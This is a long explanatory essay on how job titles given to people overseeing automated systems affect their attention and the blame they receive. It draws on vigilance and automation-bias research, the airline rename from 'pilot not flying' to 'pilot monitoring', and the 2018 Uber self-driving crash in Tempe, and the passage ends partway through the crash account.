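# How role labels given to humans in AI deployments shape their vigilance and blame

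## Role labels, attention and blame: the basic ideas

Organisations that rely on automated systems usually keep a person involved and give that person a role label, which is a title such as operator, monitor, supervisor, reviewer, approver or signatory. Research on people in these positions began with radar observers in the Second World War and later extended to computerised cockpits and control rooms. Researchers have since turned to artificial intelligence, partly because some laws now require human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

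These titles may affect how closely their holders watch the machine and whom others blame when it errs. Both possibilities matter in practice because a title is among the cheapest things an employer can change. But they are hard to test, since employers seldom change a title without changing other things too.

### One worker, several titles

A clerk at a water company might handle billing disputes with an AI system that reads each complaint alongside the meter record and drafts a decision to refund or refuse. The clerk sees the draft and presses a button to send it. Her employer could call her an operator, a reviewer or an approver without changing the screen, the button or the drafts, but an outsider would picture a different job for each label. An operator keeps the software running, a reviewer reads the meter record and forms a view, and an approver can reject the draft.

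Her actual job may match none of these. Suppose her title is reviewer, but her manager has told her to clear ninety drafts an hour and correct the spelling. This is her assigned task, and it leaves no time for reading meter records. Suppose also that the software lets her flag a refusal but not reverse it. She then has almost no authority, which here means the real power to stop, change or refuse what the system proposes.

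Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Their template for documenting human oversight has separate entries for what overseers must do, are able to do and are allowed to do. They also distinguish a role from the person in it, so a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides its mistakes is both a user and an overseer. When they applied the template to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two people who both formally held the title of overseer. They worry most about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

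Engineers say the clerk is in the loop if no letter leaves until she presses the button, and on the loop if letters leave automatically while she watches a list and can recall one. She can hold either position while doing very little. If she presses the button ninety times an hour and never opens a meter record, she generates ninety logged reviews. Each is a nominal review, one that exists on paper although nobody examined the case. Several laws try to exclude such reviews with a test of meaningful human involvement, which is whether a person took a real part in an automated decision. The wording of the test varies from law to law.

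### Three ways of missing an error

Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events that need a response. The clerk's vigilance has slipped if, late in the morning, she looks at a refusal with a misplaced decimal point and does not notice the error. Automation complacency is reduced checking by someone who has come to expect the system to work. The clerk is complacent if she no longer opens the meter records because the last thousand agreed with the drafts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. These categories overlap, and a single missed error can often fit more than one.

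*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two types of error that follow from automation bias. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow the aid without checking it or despite other evidence. Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft through 100 events that needed a response. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events, but it stayed silent on six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the other instruments contradicted. The students knew that those instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

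Over all 100 events, though, the group with the aid handled more correctly than the group without it, averaging 88.7 against 83.7. A person who relies on a good machine can therefore do better on average but worse in the few cases that were the reason for having a person there. Any role label meant to make people more attentive has to work in those cases.

### The task a label brings

A title most obviously affects attention when it comes with different work. If the water company moves the clerk from answering complaints to monitoring a system that answers them, she spends her day waiting for something to go wrong.

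Norman Mackworth studied that kind of waiting in the 1940s. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews and similar teams, reports that British airborne radar observers hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals as their watch went on, although they had trained extensively and clearly wanted to succeed. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to investigate. He built a simulated radar display, the Clock Test, on which a pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump that the observer had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same decline, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

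Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from background, from the observer's criterion, the willingness to say that a signal is there. In many vigilance studies, sensitivity held steady as detections declined, but the criterion shifted and observers became more reluctant to report anything, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. Sensitivity itself seems to decline only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events. A role label could therefore have some effect, since an employer can use words and consequences to change how readily a worker raises an alarm, but relabeling the role does not make errors less rare.

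The founding experiment on complacency is reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions, while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

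Every participant had the job of monitoring the same system, whether or not other duties competed for their attention. If the result carries over to the water company, it may matter more whether the clerk also has to answer the telephone than whether her badge has "monitor" on it.

### Expecting to give an account

The title "approver" might also make someone check more carefully than the title "operator" would, because she expects someone to ask her later why she approved. Psychologists call this accountability. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes accountability, a readiness to explain one's conduct to somebody, from responsibility, an obligation fixed in advance.

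In the founding experiment on this question, reported in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that accountability reduced automation bias. People held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than people who were not held accountable. Because the treatment specified what people were accountable for, there is little reason to think the same benefit would follow if the clerk expects questions only about her speed.

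Professionals have been less responsive than that result would suggest. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and imposed accountability on some of them, but this did not significantly change performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this correlation was found after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. Still, it fits the idea that working pilots already have a settled sense of duty, which an experimenter's instruction barely changes.

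Follow-up work is sparse. Wilkins surveyed the field for a master's thesis and found only two published studies of accountability with automation. Both were about supervising a machine, and in both the researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins tested 40 people in a game where they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures, all three about sharing and scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, the one direct measure of accountability. Wilkins reasonably called the results inconclusive.

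Older research on accountability between people gives a better idea of when a title should help. In a 1999 review that Wilkins summarises, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability helped most when people knew before making a decision that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. A job title meets the first condition, since its holder has it before the first case arrives. It often fails the second, as with the clerk, who knows that her manager would like ninety letters an hour.

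### Sharing a duty with a machine

Titles such as "second reader" or "double-checker" imply that a person or machine has already looked. Psychologists have long known that people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, an effect called social loafing. The effect is stronger when a colleague performs well and when the contributions duplicate each other. Both conditions apply to a worker who checks a reliable machine.

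Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, tested whether people put in less effort when they work with a robot. They analysed 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and bad soldering. The images were blurred except inside a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record where each person looked and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The other half received marked boards that they believed a robot arm had already inspected. The marks were perfect for the first three blocks of 80 images, but in the fourth block the robot missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for those working after the robot.

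The researchers found no difference in effort between the groups on the measures they used. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board and spent similar time on it, starting at about 19 seconds an image and falling to 11 by the end. Both reported trying hard, and they did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the robot group looked without fully taking in what they saw. If so, a manager could not have detected the problem by checking mouse movements or asking staff whether they felt responsible.

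The finding is tentative because the sample was small and the reported p-value of 0.029 accompanies a Z of −1.83, which would give a p-value of about 0.07 in a two-sided test (the researchers had predicted the direction). Loafing is also only one possible explanation. For three blocks the robot group had no unmarked defects to find, while the solo group had 24 defects in each block. Unmarked defects were therefore rarer for the robot group, as signals were rare for Mackworth's observers. The robot group also saw an hour of flawless automation, which could have made them complacent. Complacency is an imperfect explanation too, because Parasuraman and colleagues saw no such lapse when monitoring was the only task, as inspection was here.

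The labels differed between the two groups. The screen header was "Double-Check" for people who worked after the robot and "Quality Control" for people who worked alone, and the researchers recruited the groups for studies with different names. But the instructions, the red marks and a picture of the robot also differed, so the effect of the words "Double-Check" can't be separated from the effects of those other differences.

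A follow-up with human pairs partly separates the effect of the position from the effect of the information that comes with it. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), about 20 people inspected images alone in each of two experiments and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they could not see the first inspector's marks. When the marks were visible, they searched for significantly less time than first inspectors, but found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, the pairs together still found more targets than people working alone. The position of second inspector was the same in both set-ups, so seeing a colleague's answers seems to be what reduced the search time.

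The gain from a second check depends on the two inspectors making their errors independently. Cymek calculates that two independent inspectors who each catch 70 percent of defects should together catch 1 − 0.3², or 91 percent. A second inspector who mostly looks where the first one pointed adds much less than the formula implies, whatever their job title.

### Identity

Finally, someone called a reviewer may start to think of herself as a reviewer and behave like one, which is what people usually mean when they say that titles matter. The best-known evidence comes from a 2012 paper, "Enclothed Cognition", in which Hajo Adam and Adam Galinsky had some students wear the same kind of white coat, described to some as a doctor's and to others as a painter's. A third group only looked at a coat described as a doctor's. All 74 students then searched for small differences between nearly identical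 pictures, a test of sustained attention. Those wearing the "doctor's" coat found more differences than those wearing the "painter's" coat.

The doctor-or-painter comparison is close to ideal in design, because the task and the garment stayed the same and only the garment's name changed, but it is weak evidence. In 2019 Devin Burns and colleagues published a preregistered attempt to repeat another experiment from the same paper. In the original, 58 students wore either a lab coat or their own clothes while naming the colours of words that spelled other colours, and those in coats made about half as many errors on the difficult items. Burns and colleagues found no such advantage. They did not retest the doctor-or-painter comparison, so the result that bears most directly on naming has not failed to replicate. However, it rests on a small sample, comes from a paper whose first experiment did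 not replicate, and involved neither a machine nor a long shift. An employer therefore has very little evidence that the word "reviewer" alone will keep a clerk alert through her nine-hundredth letter.

### How a label could change blame

Blame is the fault people assign in their own judgement, while liability is the fault a court or regulator assigns under a rule. The two can fall on different parties. If a water company cuts off a household after a mistaken refusal, the family may blame the clerk whose name is on the letter, while a court may hold the company liable.

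Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The published article opens with the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, but Elish had posted a first version in April 2016, two years before that crash.

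The idea rests on a mismatch between control and responsibility. Automation spreads control among designers, managers, software and operators, while responsibility tends to stay with the last person to touch the machine. Elish's main industrial example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. The coverage gave less prominence to the control room's poor design and a clogging problem that managers had known about for weeks. The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish does not claim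 they were blameless, but she objects to accounts that consider only their errors.

Certification can produce the same outcome before any accident happens. Under the aviation standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

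Some operators escape blame when a machine fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses after technicians entered certain commands in rapid sequence. The display had shown that no dose was delivered. Press coverage and lawsuits targeted the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the public learned of it only after months of inquiry had traced the cause. She expects crumple zones mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident, when a visible human is the easiest explanation.

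Elish's cases show that people can be blamed for more than they controlled. They cannot show how often this happens, because she selected them to illustrate the concept and because calling blame "misattributed" assumes a correct allocation, which she has no way to measure. The cases also don't isolate the effect of a person's title, since we can't observe how blame would have fallen at Three Mile Island if the same people had been called technicians.

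There are nonetheless two plausible ways a title could affect blame. One is by shaping what observers expect of the worker. They rarely know what her instructions were, so they infer them from her title. A wrong letter looks like a software fault if the clerk was called an operator, but like an error she should have caught if she was called a reviewer. Researchers have tested such inferences by giving people short accounts of an accident and asking them to divide the blame.

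Workers may also draw such inferences about themselves. In the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people judging a moral failure by their team rated their own responsibility at 47.8 on average when their teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a human. The experiment varied the teammate, not the role label, but it suggests that people who work with an AI may accept a larger share of the fault before anyone else assigns it.

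The other route is legal, because some titles are also legal statuses that impose a duty on whoever holds them. The standard example is in United States aviation law, which makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and... the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Elish notes that the wording has stood for decades and that courts have consistently upheld it, while software took over most of the flying. That rule at least gives the pilot authority along with the duty. No such rule covers an "approver" at a water company, and the title may have no legal meaning until a statute, a contract or a professional code supplies one. The clerk therefore risks taking on the duty that the title suggests without the authority.

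### What changed besides the name?

To isolate a label's effect on attention, researchers would give two groups of clerks the same drafts, quota and powers, call one group operators and the other reviewers, and count the errors each group caught. To isolate its effect on blame, they would describe one clerk's mistake to two groups of observers and change only her title. Almost nobody runs such tests outside a laboratory. An employer who turns operators into reviewers will often also rewrite the manual, retrain the staff or add an audit, so any later improvement can't be attributed to the new label alone.

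To judge whether a new role label affected someone's work, we need to know what else changed with it. The task may have changed, as it did for the participants whom Parasuraman and colleagues relieved of steering. The worker may have seen different information, like the second inspectors who could look at their partner's marks. She may also have gained or lost the power to refuse, had more or less time for each case, or come to expect questions about her accuracy. If several of these changed along with the title, we can't attribute the result to the title. The same caution applies when a new title seems to have no effect. If a company renames its clerks reviewers, keeps the quota at ninety letters an hour and sees no fall in errors, it has learned only that the new title didn't help under that quota, and the title might still help clerks who have time to open the meter record.

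## Airline pilots: from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring"

An airliner normally has two pilots. The "pilot flying" handles the controls or manages the autopilot, while the other reads checklists, works the radio and watches for mistakes. Airlines traditionally called this other pilot the "pilot not flying". In the early 2000s some US airlines switched to "pilot monitoring", and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, endorsed the term in 2003. Proponents of the change wanted pilots to watch more closely, which makes this a rare case of an industry renaming a role to improve attention.

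"Pilot flying" and "pilot monitoring" are roles, not ranks. The captain commands every flight, but captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so each spends about half of their flights in the monitoring role. The new name did not change the captain's legal authority.

### The accidents behind the change

Much of the case for better monitoring came from *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), a study by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board. The board reviewed 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 and counted 302 errors, defined as anything a crew member did wrong, did inadequately or failed to do when necessary. Seventy of these were failures to monitor or challenge a colleague's error, and at least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In one of those 31, the captain did not work out whether the remaining fuel would get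 the aircraft to the airport, and the first officer did not voice his concern in time.

The Board found a monitoring or challenging failure in 31 of the 37 accidents, or 84 percent. Some accounts wrongly turn this into a claim that better monitoring would have prevented 84 percent of accidents. To prevent an accident, the second pilot would have had to notice the error and speak up early enough, and the first would have had to respond correctly. A more relevant figure is 51 percent, the share of accidents (19 of 37) in which nobody challenged the last error that the Board considered a cause. Even that may overstate what a challenge could have achieved, since the last error sometimes made the accident inevitable.

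The 84 percent also applies only to a selected group of accidents. US airlines of the kind the Board studied had 293 accidents in those years, and the Board selected the 37 it had investigated in depth and in which it had faulted the crew. In 29 of the 37, it also cited the weather, a mechanical failure or somebody outside the cockpit.

The NTSB also didn't know how often pilots miss each other's errors on flights that end safely. Later evidence suggests that they often do. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, cite an archive of more than 2,000 airline flights with an observer in the cockpit, in which crews failed to detect 64 percent of their unintentional errors. Most missed errors must therefore be harmless, and finding one before an accident doesn't establish that it contributed to it. The NTSB had a partial answer,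 since 53 of the 70 failures to monitor or challenge let through an error that it had already identified as a cause of the accident.

The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, or 81 percent, compared with about half of ordinary flights. Captains sometimes keep difficult flights for themselves, so the Board set aside 22 accidents in which bad weather or other circumstances might explain why the captain was at the controls. The captain was still flying in 13 of the remaining 15. The Board drew no conclusion from this, but it described how rank could make it harder to challenge a captain. First officers committed 54 of the 70 failures to monitor or challenge, and more than half of the first officers were in their first year in the position. The unchallenged errors were disproportionately decisions, such as a captain's failure to abandon a bad approach. A first officer who questions a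 decision may seem to be questioning the captain's authority, and when the error is a failure to act, there is no particular moment to speak up.

The accident records could not show whether the second pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet. This matters because "pilot monitoring" describes watching for errors but not challenging them. If the second pilot noticed the error and kept quiet in many of the 70 cases, the new title addressed the wrong failure. The Board, which did not propose a title, wanted airlines to have crews practise monitoring and challenging in simulators, and suggested that the flying pilot sometimes make a deliberate mistake for the other to catch.

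### A new title and a new manual

US Airways adopted the new title as part of a programme it developed with the pilots' union. Robert Sumwalt, an airline captain who chaired the union's human factors group, presented the programme at a safety conference in Dublin in 2002 with Ronald Thomas, who supervised flight training at the airline, and Key Dismukes, a NASA scientist. They argued that the industry had never made monitoring a primary task. An airline's list of duties for the pilot not flying typically included the radio, the landing gear, the flaps and the flight log, but not monitoring. Pilots also had reasons to neglect monitoring. For example, a first officer who put off loading take-off data to watch a complicated taxi route might annoy a captain who noticed only the delay.

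Sumwalt and colleagues conceded that the change of title might seem small, but they defended the new title because it described what the pilot should be doing rather than what the pilot was not doing.

The airline made many other changes at the same time. It added a section to its operations manual making monitoring a primary responsibility of each pilot. Both pilots now had to have taxi charts out, and both had to concentrate on levelling off during the last 1,000 feet of a climb or descent. The airline also moved some work to quieter parts of the flight. Crews were to brief each other on the approach before starting the descent, if possible, because an audit had found that crews who briefed later made 1.6 times as many errors on the way to landing. In the simulator, instructors introduced subtle faults, such as an autopilot that failed to level off. Trainees usually missed the first ones,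 but by the third session, according to Sumwalt and colleagues, they understood why monitoring mattered.

Several of these changes addressed competition from other work, a cause of poor monitoring that no role title could remove. Sumwalt and colleagues cite a NASA study of 200 incident reports in which 89 percent of monitoring errors occurred while a pilot was busy with something else. Pilots are often busy with other tasks, so this figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, but it fits what Parasuraman and colleagues found about people who monitor while doing other work.

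Several large airlines then helped the FAA revise its advice on cockpit procedures, according to *Monitoring Skills (OGHFA BN)* (2022), a briefing note on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003) said that the term "pilot not flying" "misses the point", because research, accident data and pilots' own experience all showed that pilot's importance as a monitor. The document still used the old term in places, with a note that it should be read as "pilot monitoring". A section of *Crew Resource Management Training*, the FAA's guidance on teamwork, also stresses this pilot's critical monitoring role but uses the old name, "pilot-not-flying".

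Some pilots were unimpressed. In online discussions, one called the change window dressing and described a simulator session in which he flew an aircraft with a control malfunction and also did most of the monitoring, while his co-pilot was busy with a long checklist and the flight computer. He thought "pilot monitoring" undersold the co-pilot's work. Another joked that a better title would hardly have helped him hear a controller's instruction to stop short of a runway. Defenders replied that the new term made clear to both pilots that the one not flying still had a duty to catch errors and act on them. One added that pilots tend to distrust changes introduced without training or explanation. The two sides were partly discussing different things, since a pilot can have a clearly stated duty and still be too busy to perform it.

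A before-and-after comparison might have settled some of this. In 2002 Sumwalt and colleagues were exploring ways to compare monitoring statistically before and after their programme began, but there seems to be no published test of the rename. Even a good comparison at US Airways would have measured the effect of the whole programme rather than the rename alone. According to the SKYbrary note, one part of the programme, briefing the approach earlier, significantly reduced crew errors, but the note gives no figures.

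### Where the two pilots look

Eye-tracking offers indirect evidence on whether the title "pilot monitoring" changes how people monitor. If it does, the two pilots should look in different places. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, a NASA report (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), reviewed the studies that had tracked airline pilots' eyes in realistic simulators.

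In one of these, Jarvis (2017) recorded 17 Boeing 737 crews flying instrument approaches, half of them by hand and half on autopilot. When flying by hand, the pilot flying spent more than half the time looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is climbing, diving or banking. With the autopilot on, that pilot looked at it much less and spent more than twice as long on the navigation display. The pilot monitoring's attention shifted in the same direction. Jarvis thought the crews were poorly coordinated, because the pilot monitoring could have watched the navigation display when the pilot flying was too busy to.

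Reynal and colleagues (2016) found a similar overlap on autopilot approaches. The pilot flying spent 31 percent of viewing time on the attitude indicator and the pilot monitoring 16 percent, but they barely differed on the other main instruments, with 8 and 7 percent on airspeed and 10 percent each on altitude. Mumaw and colleagues concluded that the two pilots generally look at much the same things and should complement each other more.

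Some overlap in where the pilots look is desirable, since one can't check the other's airspeed without looking at it. Take-off is a more informative comparison, because procedures give the two pilots different things to look at. In a study of A320 take-offs with ten pilots in each role, the pilot flying looked out of the window 64 percent of the time and the pilot monitoring 28 percent. The pilot monitoring spent 27 percent of the time looking at the engine display, three times the other pilot's share, and also looked more at the airspeed. On take-off, that pilot has the definite job of confirming that the engines are working and knowing when the aircraft is going too fast to stop.

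| Phase of flight and instrument | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off: view out of the window | 64% | 28% |
| Take-off: engine display | 9% | 27% |
| Autopilot approach: attitude indicator | 31% | 16% |
| Autopilot approach: airspeed | 8% | 7% |
| Autopilot approach: altitude | 10% | 10% |

*Share of viewing time, from two simulator studies reviewed by Mumaw and colleagues.*

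The two phases differ in many ways besides the procedures, and the studies used different aircraft. Still, the pattern suggests that pilots divide the monitoring when someone has told them what to watch. Airlines typically give the two roles different duties but, as Mumaw and colleagues note, don't specify in detail how their monitoring should differ.

Pilots with the same title also monitor differently. Dehais and colleagues (2017) had 12 crews fly an approach that they unexpectedly had to abandon, then compared the six crews that handled it best with the other six. The largest difference was between the pilots monitoring. Those in the better crews spent 19 percent of their time looking at the airspeed, while those in the other crews spent less than 12 percent. With six crews in each group, this only suggests that the second pilot's attention affects how well the aircraft is flown.

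People can look at an error without noticing it, as Cymek and colleagues suspected of their circuit-board inspectors. In a study published in 2000, Mumaw and others had 20 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator and three times switched the autopilot display to a mode that was wrong for that part of the flight. Pilots looked at the wrong mode in 31 instances but called it out as an error in only one. In the others, they may not have taken in what they saw, or may not have understood the autopilot well enough to recognise the problem. Calling someone "pilot monitoring" is unlikely to improve their understanding of the autopilot.

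None of these studies compared pilots under the old title with pilots under the new one, so they can show how people called "pilot monitoring" behave, but not whether the name changed their behaviour.

### Crashes under the new title

In February 2009 the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 let their aircraft get too slow on the approach to Buffalo, New York, and lost control of it. The NTSB attributed both pilots' failure to detect the problem to "a significant breakdown in their monitoring responsibilities and workload management" (quoted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring*, 2014). In July 2013 Asiana Flight 214 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit a seawall short of the runway. The NTSB again listed inadequate monitoring of airspeed among the causes. Asiana is a South Korean airline, however, and the FAA's advice was written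 for US carriers.

*Pilot Monitoring* (Jackman, 2013) reports that Sumwalt, by then an NTSB member, told a safety conference that October that failure to monitor was "a factor we're seeing over and over". This was a decade after the FAA had endorsed the title he had argued for. The accidents show that the title did not guarantee monitoring, but not that it had no effect, because nobody records the accidents that a second pilot prevents. Supporters of the rename can't cite the historically low accident rate at the time as evidence that it worked, because aircraft, training and air traffic control had all improved too.

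The accident reports are more informative about fault. Investigators seem to have assigned it according to the duties in the airline's procedures, whatever the pilot's title. The NTSB was already faulting second pilots for not challenging errors before "monitoring" was in their title. Its 1994 study counted a failure to challenge as a separate error by the person who should have spoken. In eight of the 19 accidents in which the last causal error went unchallenged, the Board had included that silence in its official statement of the probable cause. In the Colgan crash, it faulted both pilots' monitoring, including that of the pilot flying. But professional investigators read the manuals, while passengers, journalists and juries may rely more on the title. The accident reports don't show how those groups assign blame.

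### Defining the job

More than ten years after the FAA adopted the term, many pilots still had little idea what it required. Nat Iyengar, who served on an industry working group on monitoring, told the National Business Aviation Association that most pilots had received no training or guidance on how to monitor efficiently. Instructors typically told pilots what to monitor but said little about how (NBAA, 2014), partly because there was no simple routine to teach. Mumaw and colleagues found that no researcher had identified a meaningful pattern of scanning the whole flight deck that distinguishes skilled pilots.

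The FAA's safety alert *Roles and Responsibilities for Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)* (2015) asked operators to define the two pilots' roles in writing. The agency had found that airlines' manuals "do not always clearly define the roles and associated tasks", as AIN's *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles* (2015) reported. The alert said the pilot monitoring should keep track of the aircraft's current and projected path, its systems and the air traffic controllers' instructions, call out any deviation, and intervene if necessary. A pilot flying who had to attend to something else should first hand over the controls, with both pilots confirming the exchange aloud.

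The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) replaced the 2003 guidance and put monitoring duties in its title. It also advised airlines to train pilots to recognise when a colleague is losing track of the flight path, plan other work around the riskiest parts of the flight, and practise intervening.

To intervene, the pilot monitoring needs authority as well as attention. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint body of government and industry, studied 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost control of the aircraft or came close to it. Its *Enhanced Crew Resource Management (CRM) Training* (2022) reported that the pilot monitoring was often unable to convey how serious the situation was. CAST asked airlines to teach the pilot monitoring to point out the deviation, then propose a course of action, and finally take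 the controls if that is the only way to prevent an accident. It also asked airlines to rehearse these steps in simulators, including cases where the pilot flying no longer knows what the aircraft is doing.

Permission to take over does not remove the difficulty that the NTSB described in 1994. A first officer must still decide, perhaps within seconds, that the captain is wrong enough to justify taking over. Mumaw and colleagues mention crews in which the pilot monitoring seized the controls and prevented a crash, and others in which that pilot was well aware of a worsening problem but did not step in. The pilots who did not step in had still done the monitoring that their title describes.

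The new title "pilot monitoring" could also lead the other pilot to conclude that monitoring is somebody else's job. There is no evidence on how many pilots think so, but industry guidance has tried to prevent it. The Flight Safety Foundation guide states that all crew members are responsible for monitoring as a primary task. International guidance from 2016 advised airlines to teach the difference between monitoring as a task, which both pilots perform all the time, and monitoring as a role, which one of them holds for part of a flight.

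Some evidence suggests that monitoring is worth this effort. According to the Flight Safety Foundation guide, crews whom cockpit observers rated "poor" or "marginal" at monitoring mismanaged three times as many errors as crews rated "good" or "outstanding". This is a correlation, and the same observers may have rated a crew's monitoring lower because they had just watched it mishandle an error. Mumaw and colleagues doubt that urging pilots to be vigilant will achieve much, because nobody can pay full attention for a whole duty period. They favour teaching pilots to understand the situation well enough to know what they should see next, so that a wrong reading surprises them.

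CAST estimated that its programme would cost $11.4 million, including $300,000 to revise the FAA's guidance and $7 million to revise the airlines' training. It closed the last items in 2022, after airlines reported that they had changed their training and set up ways to review it. CAST tracked whether airlines had carried out the programme, but its closing record includes no measurement of whether pilots had become better at monitoring.

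## Uber's vehicle operator in the 2018 Tempe crash

In 2017 Uber cut the number of operators in each of its self-driving test cars from two to one but kept the title "vehicle operator". US airlines had instead changed the second pilot's title and kept both pilots in the cockpit. In March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. After the crash, Uber redesigned the job and renamed it "mission specialist".

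### Two jobs become one

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group originally put two people in each of its test cars. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and stood ready to take over. The other, an "event tagger", followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Ideally the two talked throughout the drive, with the person at the wheel calling out a cyclist or a stop sign and the tagger confirming that the software had detected it, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). This gave the person at the wheel a reason to keep watching the road and a companion who would notice if she stopped.

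Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. It had installed a tablet that let an operator log an event with a touch or two, and it told the NTSB that one person could now do both jobs, which let it run more cars. Some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two people per car. Vasquez had joined Uber's programme in June 2017 and begun training as a tagger. She switched to the solo job on October 25.

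The title "vehicle operator" now covered more work. Uber's procedures required the operator to watch both the road and the software, hold her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and log unusual events on the tablet, which meant looking away from the road. She could take control immediately by steering, braking or accelerating, but Uber expected her to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misidentified something.

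Some operators found it harder to leave their phones alone once they worked by themselves. On his first solo day, Adam Caplinger took a photograph at a red light and reported himself. The car's video showed that he had kept typing while the car was moving, which he did not remember. Uber fired him. It also fired Flavio Beltran after a colleague saw him photographing a plane's vapour trail. Beltran had designed the office poster warning operators not to use their phones. Both men told Wired that they would not have done it with a second person in the car. They had an obvious interest in blaming the policy of working alone, but their explanation is plausible.

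Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, retraining nine and firing nine. This count can't show whether working alone made phone use more common, because it covers months before and after the merger, and managers seldom checked the videos unless someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos. She had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

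### The last six seconds

On the night of the crash, Vasquez was finishing her second lap of an 11.2-mile test route that she had completed 73 times in self-driving mode. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. According to the NTSB, its radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. The classification then changed several times between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

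The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding Herzberg would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.7 g. The car could brake at about 0.92 g. Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in such cases, partly to guard against false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. However, the operator received no alert when this second began.

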